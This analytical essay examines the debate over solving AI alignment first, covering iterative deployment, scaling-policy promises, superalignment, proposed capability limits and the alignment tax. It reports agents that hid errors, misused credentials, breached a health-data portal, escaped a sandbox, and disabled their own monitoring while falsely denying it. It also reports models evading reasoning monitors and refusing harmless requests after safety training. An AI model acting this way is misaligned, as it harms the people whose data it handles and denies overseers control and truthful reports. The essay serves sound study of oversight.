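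Some defenders of that claim think present models are the wrong kind of system to study. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* argues that an AGI need not think as language models do or share their limitations. According to *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, the pessimistic view depends on the belief that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, so that an AGI works in a qualitatively different way from anything before it. That belief is hard to reconcile with models that have improved gradually at a very wide range of tasks, though it could still be true of some future design.

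Yudkowsky used an analogy with evolution to argue that fixes might not keep working. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, and for a long time their drives served that end well enough. Then, in a very short time by evolution's standards, people invented many things, including contraception, which let them satisfy those drives without having children. He expected that a sharp gain in an AI's abilities would likewise break many safeguards at once.

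Christiano preferred to compare training to animal breeding, since developers can choose what they select for. He guessed that people bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behavior, though the breeding might stop working far beyond that range. He also denied that a fix would have to survive a single large jump in intelligence, because developers can keep training an AI as it gradually becomes more intelligent. He disputed how soon fixes would fail but accepted that they might fail eventually. However, continuous training does not protect against faults that the trainers cannot see.

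### Help from weaker AIs

Karnofsky had raised the possibility in 2013 that AI could help. He said the right laboratory was one "where you're able to poke your AI", and that without better AI tools the odds of solving the problem were basically zero. According to MIRI's summary of the conversation, Yudkowsky replied that there might be no time left to use the tools once they were much better, and that an AI able to help a great deal might not be safe.

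In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky added that people could not check such an AI's work. He argued that if they could foresee all the effects of its plan, the AI would be much weaker than they were in that field, and so of little use. Christiano replied that checking is much easier than inventing in virtually every field of research. He expected AI to suggest ideas and find flaws in them well before it could double the pace of AI research. By the time it could do that, he thought, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly.

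Christiano was right that AI would do a good deal of research before it became a superintelligence, as its share of the work at Anthropic shows. It is less certain that people can check its work on alignment. A computer can check a mathematical proof because mathematicians have long agreed on what counts as one. Nobody has an equivalent test for a claim that a new AI will still behave well once it is more capable than its testers. AI also speeds up the work of making AI more capable, so it gives alignment researchers more time only if enough of its help goes to them. Christiano himself said that AI assistance does not make the problem go away.

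### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument for a general audience in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers can experiment only before an AI is able to defeat humanity, but their methods have to work afterward. The book compares this with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, where faults are also hard to correct in time.

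Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, and the philosopher William MacAskill both take the danger seriously, but in their reviews they objected that the book relies on a sudden jump in ability without making much of a case for one. If AI improves gradually, the last systems before the dividing line may closely resemble the first ones after it, so experiments on the earlier systems should be informative about the later ones. MacAskill also thought the book engaged too little with earlier criticism and with recent progress in machine learning.

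A defender can answer that even gradual progress must at some point produce the first AI that could win. That is true, and it shows that there will be a critical try, but it doesn't show that the try will be blind, which the book needs in order to be as confident as its title. The size of the step matters for the same reason that it matters whether the 10,001st case resembles the first 10,000. But an AI might also behave differently because it recognizes that it can now win, even if its abilities have barely changed. This seems the best reply open to Yudkowsky and Soares, since it needs no jump in ability.

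### How much of the argument survives

A few critics reject the whole argument. An economist replying to Yudkowsky on Econlib (2016) found his scenarios implausible and called the fact that AI is not automatically nice "a flimsy reason to worry", since humanity isn't automatically nice either. But people have roughly equal abilities and depend on one another, so the comparison does little to reassure anyone who expects a superintelligence. The economist mainly doubted that one would appear, and said he would be grateful just to have self-driving cars within ten years.

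Critics like Christiano differ from MIRI mainly about how strong the premises are, and this greatly changes the conclusion. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he put the risk from a failure of alignment, narrowly defined, at about 10 percent. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments intervene aggressively. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the gap is far too wide for definitions to explain.

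The demand that alignment be solved before AGI has been narrowed. It made sense when people expected AGI to become superintelligent within weeks, and it still applies to any AI that might improve that suddenly. Researchers had good reason to relax it once they could experiment on increasingly general systems that could not yet overpower anyone. Whether alignment must be solved before superintelligence is still an open question, because nobody has built a superintelligence.

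Companies, by contrast, went ahead because their products worked. Christiano warned in 2022 that developers would probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, and so would not be forced to solve it until it was too late. Commercial success is therefore poor evidence that the problem can wait.

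## Learning from released systems instead

Companies that released AI before anyone had solved alignment had an argument for doing so as well as a commercial motive. OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, in which a developer releases AI systems step by step, finds their faults in use and corrects them before releasing anything much more capable. Developers later also promised to strengthen their safeguards or stop when their systems reached set levels of capability, and hoped that each generation of AI would help align the next.

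### From GPT-2 to a strategy

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, but published only a small version. The company feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two outside researchers had built their own copy.

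In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" in retrospect, but credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. GPT-2 turned out to do little harm, but OpenAI could not have known that in early 2019, and delaying the full release by nine months did not set it back much. The staged release showed what people would do with a model, but not what a capable agent might do against its users' wishes, which the later strategy also needed to test.

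In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that gradual releases would give governments and the public time to adapt and let the company learn from experience. It added that it would change its plans if the risks of deployment came to outweigh the benefits. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) put more weight on research than on release. It argued that safety researchers need the most capable models to study because some faults appear only in them. It also acknowledged that alignment might not be solvable in time, in which case Anthropic would try to warn the world.

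Some safety researchers outside the companies also expected gradual correction to work. In a 2019 interview, Rohin Shah estimated a 90 percent chance that AI would be safe without additional intervention, largely because he expected AI to progress gradually and researchers to fix problems as they came up.

Release has a clear advantage over testing because it provides many more trials. If a fault appears once in a million conversations, a developer that runs 10,000 tests has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. If users hold a hundred million conversations a day, the fault will appear about a hundred times on the first day. But these extra trials help only if someone recognizes it as a fault, the harm is small enough to recover from, and the developer can repair the cause.

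### Faults that developers corrected

The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT sycophantic met these conditions fairly well. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025, users soon posted examples of the chatbot praising terrible ideas, and the company began to withdraw it on April 28. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that its usual tests, and a trial with a small share of users, had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the positive results. It has since added a test for sycophancy.

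Anyone could spot this fault by reading a reply, and OpenAI could go back to the previous version. But learning from use works less well when users enjoy the fault. Users' thumbs-up ratings had helped cause this problem, because people often like flattery.

Developers also catch some faults before release. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that, in two tests, GPT-6.2 Astra failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file, more often than its predecessor did. OpenAI said that extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduced the omissions. This fix is useful, but the tendency presumably remains wherever those instructions are missing.

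### Faults that lasted for months

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of agents misbehaving, the first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The models hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online. OpenAI also introduced an internal process for staff to report safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

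Four more cases followed in October, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. The four cases brought the published total to 19, most from May or June.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

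On October 20 OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. A company that can't explain a fault can't be confident it has removed it, even if it can block it.

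A cautious release cannot prevent harm that a model does while its developer is still training it. Iterative deployment treats release as the start of the danger, but Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* points out that the six September cases involved unreleased models in training and evaluation. The delays are also a problem. OpenAI took three days to act on the sycophancy that users had noticed, but months to find or disclose some of the agent incidents. A company may train another generation of models in that time.

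Testing may also be getting less informative. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026) quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The model scored about the same as its predecessor on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but those scores are less reassuring if it recognizes more of the tests.

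### Yudkowsky's series of disasters

Yudkowsky said in 2013 that a series of gradually worsening AI disasters would make him more optimistic, but he did not expect one. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, he goes on to say that he doesn't expect civilization to encounter the kind of problems that come after a self-improving AI takes off.

Something like the beginning of his series has now happened. AI agents have caused real incidents, some serious enough to involve a national government, long before any AI could overpower humanity. This is evidence against the early assumption that nothing worth responding to would happen before the decisive event.

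The incidents cannot yet be charted reliably, though. Most of the detailed reports come from one company, which chooses what to publish and how to rate it. In early October, Altman said that OpenAI would disclose more cases but none as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). A graph of the 19 cases by date would misleadingly show a decline after a peak in May and June, because some cases take months to come to light and the latest months will always look quieter than they were. The incidents are also far from being disasters.

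Yudkowsky hoped that such a series would help civilization handle the problem well, and there are some signs of this. In September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox (a closed environment meant to keep it away from other systems), OpenAI by its own account stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time. But the published remedies mostly concern supervision and security. They don't include a way to find out what a model is trying to do, which was the problem Yudkowsky thought people would fail to solve in time.

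The public may also come to tolerate incidents as a drawback of the technology if each is only slightly worse than the last and the products are useful and profitable.

### Promises to stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) was an attempt to decide in advance when to stop learning by release. It defined levels of capability, set safeguards for each, and committed the company to pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic was to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective computing power and at least every three months, even during training. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023), which followed in December, ruled out further development of any model whose risk stayed "critical" after safeguards were applied.

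These rules affected at least one release. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give substantial help to someone making a chemical or biological weapon, so it released the model with the safeguards for the next level. Because it had prepared those safeguards in time, it did not have to pause.

The rules worked less well once test results became hard to interpret. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was right to release that model in February 2026 at the same safety level, but that its process was breaking down and would not reliably give the right answer for Opus 5.

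Later that month Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It said that tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company could hardly achieve some of the higher-level safeguards alone. It also argued that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it was leading the field and judged the risk of catastrophe significant, and it promised to publish regular risk reports.

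Unclear tests are a poor reason to drop a promise to pause, since a company that cannot tell whether its model is dangerous has more reason to be careful. The argument about less careful developers is better, but it was already available when Anthropic made the promise in 2023. Anthropic hoped then that its example would lead to binding rules for everyone, and by 2026 that had not happened. This is a fair reason to think a unilateral pause would achieve less than the company once hoped, but it is not evidence that a pause would be unnecessary.

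Risk reports can partly replace such a promise if outsiders can check them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report relied substantially on non-public evidence, some of which METR saw. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose the redactions and was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic now plans to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk staff, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

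These steps did not satisfy the critics. On November 18, 2026, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers cited the dropped promise. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead. But the complaint about the promise is accurate. Anthropic had good reasons to doubt that pausing alone would help, but dropping the promise still removed the protection it had offered.

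### AI that helps align its successors

OpenAI made AI assistance the center of its alignment plans in July 2023. It created a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to build an AI about as good as a human alignment researcher. Many copies of that AI would then work on aligning superintelligence. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then and aimed to solve the main technical problems in four years.

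The team's best-known experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, 2023), looked at whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. The researchers had a model about as capable as GPT-2 label examples, mistakes included, and trained GPT-4 on the labels. They measured how much of GPT-4's advantage survived:

recovered share = (student − weak) / (strong − weak)

Here "weak" is the supervisor's accuracy, "student" is GPT-4's accuracy after learning from the supervisor's labels, and "strong" is GPT-4's accuracy after learning from correct labels. A share of 0 means GPT-4 did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well with the supervisor's labels as with correct ones.

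The share was close to 80 percent on language tasks with a method that encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers. But ordinary training recovered only about 10 percent on a task closer to alignment, predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer. The researchers could calculate these shares only because they had the correct answers, which people supervising a superintelligence would not have.

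OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders left. Leike complained that safety had taken second place to products. Altman and Brockman replied that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI and that empirical understanding could help, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*. They restated the case for iterative deployment but did not answer Leike's complaint.

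The idea of automated research lasted longer than the team. In autumn 2025, OpenAI aimed to have an AI that could do research by itself by March 2028. By June 2026, Altman and Pachocki expected only that AI might do a significant fraction of the company's research alongside its researchers (*Built for broad benefit*, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* leaves open whether the change was for technical or social reasons.

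The agent incidents are another reason for caution about this plan. Some of the agents in OpenAI's reports had hidden their own errors, and an AI that does this is a poor choice for detecting the same behavior in other AIs. How well people supervise the research therefore matters as much as how much of it AI can do. Anthropic has begun to publish measurements of both.

### Limits that depend on safeguards

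By late 2026 the leading companies were again discussing whether some safety work had to come first. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had raised a version of this, suggesting that developers might agree to limit how fast frontier capability grew each year. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based partly on perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

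Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Suppose the model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the *n* pieces of text that actually come next. Then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

If the model gives every correct piece a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. Under Pachocki's proposal, a developer would not cross a given limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone.

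Altman and Brockman took up the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and said these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

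*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the essay's warning that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". On that view, which goes further than the early demand for alignment, solving alignment would not be enough to justify building such a system.

The proposal is much less definite about obligations. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In his commentary on *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), the education researcher Stephen Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh but fair to the current text, since a limit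 with no value cannot stop anyone. Anthropic's 2023 policy was far more specific, but its promise to pause lasted less than three years. Still, a shared limit would answer the objection that led Anthropic to withdraw that promise, because careful developers would not be stopping alone.

On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, but doubts that loss alone is a good basis for limits. Loss measures only the first stage of training and misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and OpenAI's later o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability.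 The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also objected that a developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. He added that companies facing a limit on the first stage would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

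His objections to loss as the only measure are convincing, though Pachocki had also proposed other measurements. Better measures would not settle how much safety is enough. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if good operating practices and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. He grants that, in practice, safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for what it is trying to build.

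### Three verdicts on solving alignment first

The demand that alignment be solved before anyone deploys any AI is *refuted*, though few early writers made it. Since 2019, developers have released imperfectly aligned systems and corrected some serious faults that their own tests had missed, so people had good reason to reject this version of the demand.

The demand that alignment be solved before AGI still applies, but to fewer cases, and the record since 2019 helps show which ones. Developers can learn from use when a fault is visible and they can undo the harm. They should require stronger evidence of safety in advance for models that recognize tests or that can do serious damage during training. Companies relaxed the demand partly because experience supported doing so, but when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it had no evidence that its models no longer needed one.

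Whether alignment must be solved before superintelligence is still an open question, and the companies have not really abandoned the view that it must. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) accepted that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. The proposals of late 2026 would require some work on alignment and control before each further step, but so far none of them obliges a company to stop.

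## The assumption that safety would be a heavy competitive cost

MIRI expected careless AI projects to finish before careful ones because they could skip the work of making their AI safe. Researchers call the money, time and performance lost to this work the alignment tax, or safety tax. The early plans assumed the tax would be high enough to determine who built AGI first. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes the two extremes. If there is no tax, an aligned AI performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. At the maximum tax, an AI loses all of its performance when it is aligned.

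### Three kinds of tax and two responses

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, divided the tax into three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

- Performance: the aligned model does some task worse than an unaligned one would.
- Development: aligning the model takes researchers' time, computing power and payments to the people who judge its answers.
- Time to deployment: customers have to wait while the developer turns a raw model into one fit for release.

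He suggested measuring the performance tax by the extra computing power an aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If it has to write two answers every time and keep the better one, its running cost doubles, which is a tax of 100 percent. If it has to write four answers for a tenth of its tasks and one for the rest, the average is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 answers, so the tax is 30 percent. (Leike's own figure is 40 percent, which counts all four answers as extra.)

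Leike thought that even 10 percent could be too much in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch from one company's language model to another's. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 may have been an example. It launched with strict safeguards that also hindered some legitimate uses, and two competitors with fewer safeguards, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, found more users. Leike acknowledged that the products also differed in other ways. Even a company without competitors would dislike the tax, since customers pay less for a weaker model and every day of delay means lost sales.

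According to the EA Forum, Paul Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with the alignment tax. Developers can be brought to accept it, by persuading them individually or helping them agree to accept it together. It can also be lowered, by advancing kinds of AI that are easier to align or making existing kinds easier to align. Researchers can work on lowering the tax without anyone's permission, but getting every developer to accept it requires agreements or laws, such as the shared limits that OpenAI proposed in November 2026.

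### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the early assumption into a mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

score = c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0.

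Suppose there are two teams, μ is 1, neither team knows how capable either of them is, and each thinks the other's success would be as bad as a disaster. If both choose the same level of safety, *s*, each wins half the time. If one team then lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε. A win is worth *s* on average, so the team gains ε*s*. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster rises by ε, so it loses ε/2 on average. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* is 0.5. At any higher level, a team does better by lowering its safety, so both end up at 0.5, and the chance of a disaster is 50 percent.

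Now suppose safety slows a team only half as much, so that the score is *c* − *s*/2. Lowering safety by ε raises the chance of winning by only ε/2, which is worth ε*s*/2, while the loss is still ε/2. The gain and loss are equal when *s* is 1. Neither team gains by lowering its safety, and the chance of a disaster falls to zero.

More generally, if the score is c − ks and there are *n* teams, each team chooses

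s = μ / (k × e × n)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Here *e* measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 for not at all to 1 for as much as a disaster. With five hostile teams, halving the cost of safety is not enough. Each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster, and *k* would have to fall to 0.2 before all five chose complete safety.

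Armstrong and colleagues kept *k* at 1 and varied μ instead, which has the same effect because only the ratio between the two matters. They advised steering research toward approaches where a team gains little by taking risks. The danger in their model therefore depends as much on the size of the safety tax as on the race. If safety made a team faster, *k* would be negative and no team would have reason to skimp on it.

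### What the first measurements found

When researchers began to measure the alignment tax on language models, they found it was smaller than early writers had assumed. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) reported that modest alignment measures did not make large models perform worse.

A few months later, a result from OpenAI changed most people's view. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts and to rank the answers of GPT-3, its main language model at the time. OpenAI used this material to train new versions of GPT-3, called InstructGPT. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original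 GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time. On tasks where the answer should contain only information the user had supplied, InstructGPT made things up in 21 percent of cases and GPT-3 in 41 percent.

The training made the model worse at several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text removed most of the loss, and the contractors liked the answers just as much.

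The development tax was small too. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. The two main stages of training the largest InstructGPT took 4.9 and 60 petaflop/s-days, together less than 2 percent as much. Leike roughly guessed that the whole project, including staff and experiments, cost 5 to 20 percent of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. He added that most of this work would have been the same for a model ten times larger, so the share should fall as models grow.

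At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of many sizes to help users and refuse harmful requests, and reported the results in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Small models did worse on a wide variety of tests after the training, losses the researchers called severe taxes. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before when answering without worked examples, and about as well as before when given a few. Similar training also improved the programming ability of models that had already learned to code. Bai and colleagues concluded that there was "little reason to deploy models that have not been finetuned for alignment".

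That conclusion was right about the tests they ran, but "alignment" covered both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT mainly to do what users asked, and it usually did so even when the request was harmful. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did. Anthropic also trained its models to avoid harm, and found that a system trained to judge only helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Larger models were better at combining the two, but some conflict remained.

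### Safety training and reasoning

The tax appeared again in 2025, this time in models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. One version of the training data had a short, fixed thought followed by a flat refusal, while the other had long reasoning before each response. The researchers then measured the model's average score on three math and science tests and how often it gave harmful answers to harmful questions.

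| Stage of training | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning to reason | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| After learning to reason | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| After adding short refusals | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| After adding long, reasoned responses | 56.3 | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals made the model safe but left it worse at reasoning than it was before it had been trained to reason. Training on long reasoning preserved most of that ability but only half solved the safety problem. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable, at least when safety training comes after reasoning training.

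Later work suggests that "unavoidable" was too strong. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that much of the damage came from training a model on text written by another model. They had a 7-billion-parameter model rephrase the safety examples before it learned from them. Training on the original short refusals lowered its reasoning score from 57.8 to 18.5, while training on the rephrased ones lowered it only to 48.7, avoiding about three-quarters of the loss. On one test, harmful answers fell from 55.1 percent before safety training to 1.2 percent with the original examples and 1.9 percent with the rephrased ones. The method helped much less with another set of examples, raising the reasoning score by only 3.4 points.

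Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, went further by changing how the model learns. At each step of training they calculated two changes to the model, one that would improve its safety (g_s) and one that would improve its reasoning (g_r). They then corrected the safety change:

corrected g_s = g_s − [min(0, g_s · g_r) / |g_r|²] × g_r

When the two changes conflict, the product g_s · g_r is negative, and the formula removes the part of the safety change that would undo the reasoning. Otherwise, it leaves the safety change as it is.

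The method worked well by the usual measure. A 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while its general score fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. But the model became much worse at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. On tests of harmless requests, many of which resemble dangerous ones, it refused 47.7 percent, up from 4.7 percent. Adding harmless examples to the training lowered this to 22.3 percent but made the model slightly less safe.

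Sun and colleagues say the method effectively eliminates the safety tax, which is true if the tax means only a loss of reasoning ability. By Leike's definition, refusing legitimate work is also a performance tax, and here it is a large one. Ordinary users would meet far fewer wrongful refusals than these figures suggest, since the tests concentrate on confusing cases. The method also adds computing time that neither score includes, because the model learns to assess the safety of each request before answering, even when someone only wants help with a spreadsheet.

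Most of these experiments used small models, and Bai and colleagues had warned in 2022 that small models can be a misleading guide to how much performance large ones lose. Sun and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 86.6 to 85.3, while its score for reasoning safely about risky requests rose from 38 to 73. The loss was modest, though one knowledge test does not measure everything a customer might want.

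The tax may be lower still if developers start safety work during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic text to the pretraining data and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. It argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique that fits into their existing training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier methods had reduced the tax but that a slight drawback remained. That still seems accurate if the drawback includes wrongful refusals.

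### Why customers pay for some alignment

InstructGPT did well because a raw language model is awkward to use. It has learned to continue text, so it may answer a question with more questions, as if writing a worksheet. People want a model that does what they mean. Training a model on their judgments makes it both more aligned and a better product, so a developer that skipped this training would lose customers, and in the racing model this kind of safety has a negative *k*. Ouyang and colleagues thought that, for OpenAI's customers at the time, spending more on aligning existing models was better value than training larger ones.

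Early writers did not foresee that customers would reward safe behavior, and this demand is the main reason to think they overestimated the competitive disadvantage of safety. But customers can reward only the behavior they notice and care about. A customer who gives a model 10,000 tasks a year has about a 0.1 percent chance each year of encountering a fault that appears once in ten million tasks. That customer has little reason to switch to a safer but slower competitor, even if the fault appears many times a year across all the developer's users.

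Often the harm also falls on someone other than the customer. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Australian patients, who had no say in how much OpenAI spent on preventing it. And when the customer is the source of the danger, such as someone who wants help making a weapon, they see a refusal as a defect.

A developer has some reason to prevent rare disasters, because a disaster could ruin the company. But the company can lose no more than it is worth, while a catastrophe could cost the rest of the world far more, so its own interest justifies less spending on prevention than the public interest does. The incentive is even weaker for faults that the model hides, because neither the customer nor the developer knows they exist.

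### Concentrating the cost on risky actions

Protection against rare disasters might be affordable if developers did not have to pay for it on every action. A proposal from 2026 is to use slow, expensive and carefully vetted agents for the few actions that could cause a catastrophe, and ordinary agents for everything else. If a share *f* of actions costs *m* times as much as usual, the total bill is

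total = 1 + f × (m − 1)

times what it was before. If 1 percent of actions cost twenty times as much, the total is 1 + 0.01 × 19 = 1.19, a rise of 19 percent. Treating every action in this way would raise the bill by 1,900 percent.

A 19 percent increase is still nearly twice what Leike thought might be prohibitive. To keep the increase below 10 percent at the same multiple, the expensive share of actions would have to stay at about half a percent. That share could easily grow as companies hand more consequential work to AI, and at 5 percent the bill would almost double.

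The plan also works only if someone can identify the dangerous actions beforehand. If the sorting misses one in ten, that one gets ordinary treatment, and spending more on the other nine doesn't reduce the risk it poses. Some dangerous actions look routine. The OpenAI agents that weakened their own safety monitoring had received ordinary instructions, so a filter that sorted work by its stated purpose would probably have missed the danger. Harm could also come from many small steps that each look harmless.

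Restricting access would make the sorting easier. Most firms let only a few employees move money out of the bank account, and everyone else has to send them a request. Developers could similarly deny ordinary agents the passwords and permissions that dangerous actions require, which would protect against some sorting mistakes. The expensive agents would then have to actually be safer, since checking an action twenty times achieves little if all twenty checks miss the same thing.

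These conditions are easiest to meet inside an AI company, which knows its own systems and can decide which work is sensitive. Leike pointed out that a high tax matters less for AI that does alignment research, because it is not competing for customers. If such research would cost 1 percent as much as developing a new model, a tax of 1,000 percent would raise that to only 11 percent. Any delay from the tax would still matter if research on making AI more capable continued in the meantime.

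### Costs that benchmarks miss

Tests of a finished model measure only the performance tax, not the time alignment takes. Leike wrote that OpenAI took about nine months to align GPT-3 but could by then produce a pretty good model in three by reusing data and code. He did not expect this to continue indefinitely. The methods rely on people who can tell a good answer from a bad one, so developers will need new methods once models do work that people struggle to judge.

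Withholding or delaying a release can weaken a company's competitive position far more than safety training does. OpenAI lost little by holding back GPT-2 for nine months in 2019, when it had few customers and weak competition. The same delay today could leave a company a generation behind its competitors. Fear of falling behind was one reason Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally.

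Safety work also takes staff and computing power. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power, a far larger share than the fraction of GPT-3's training compute that InstructGPT had needed. The two shares are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that OpenAI expected aligning superintelligence to take far more resources than aligning a chatbot.

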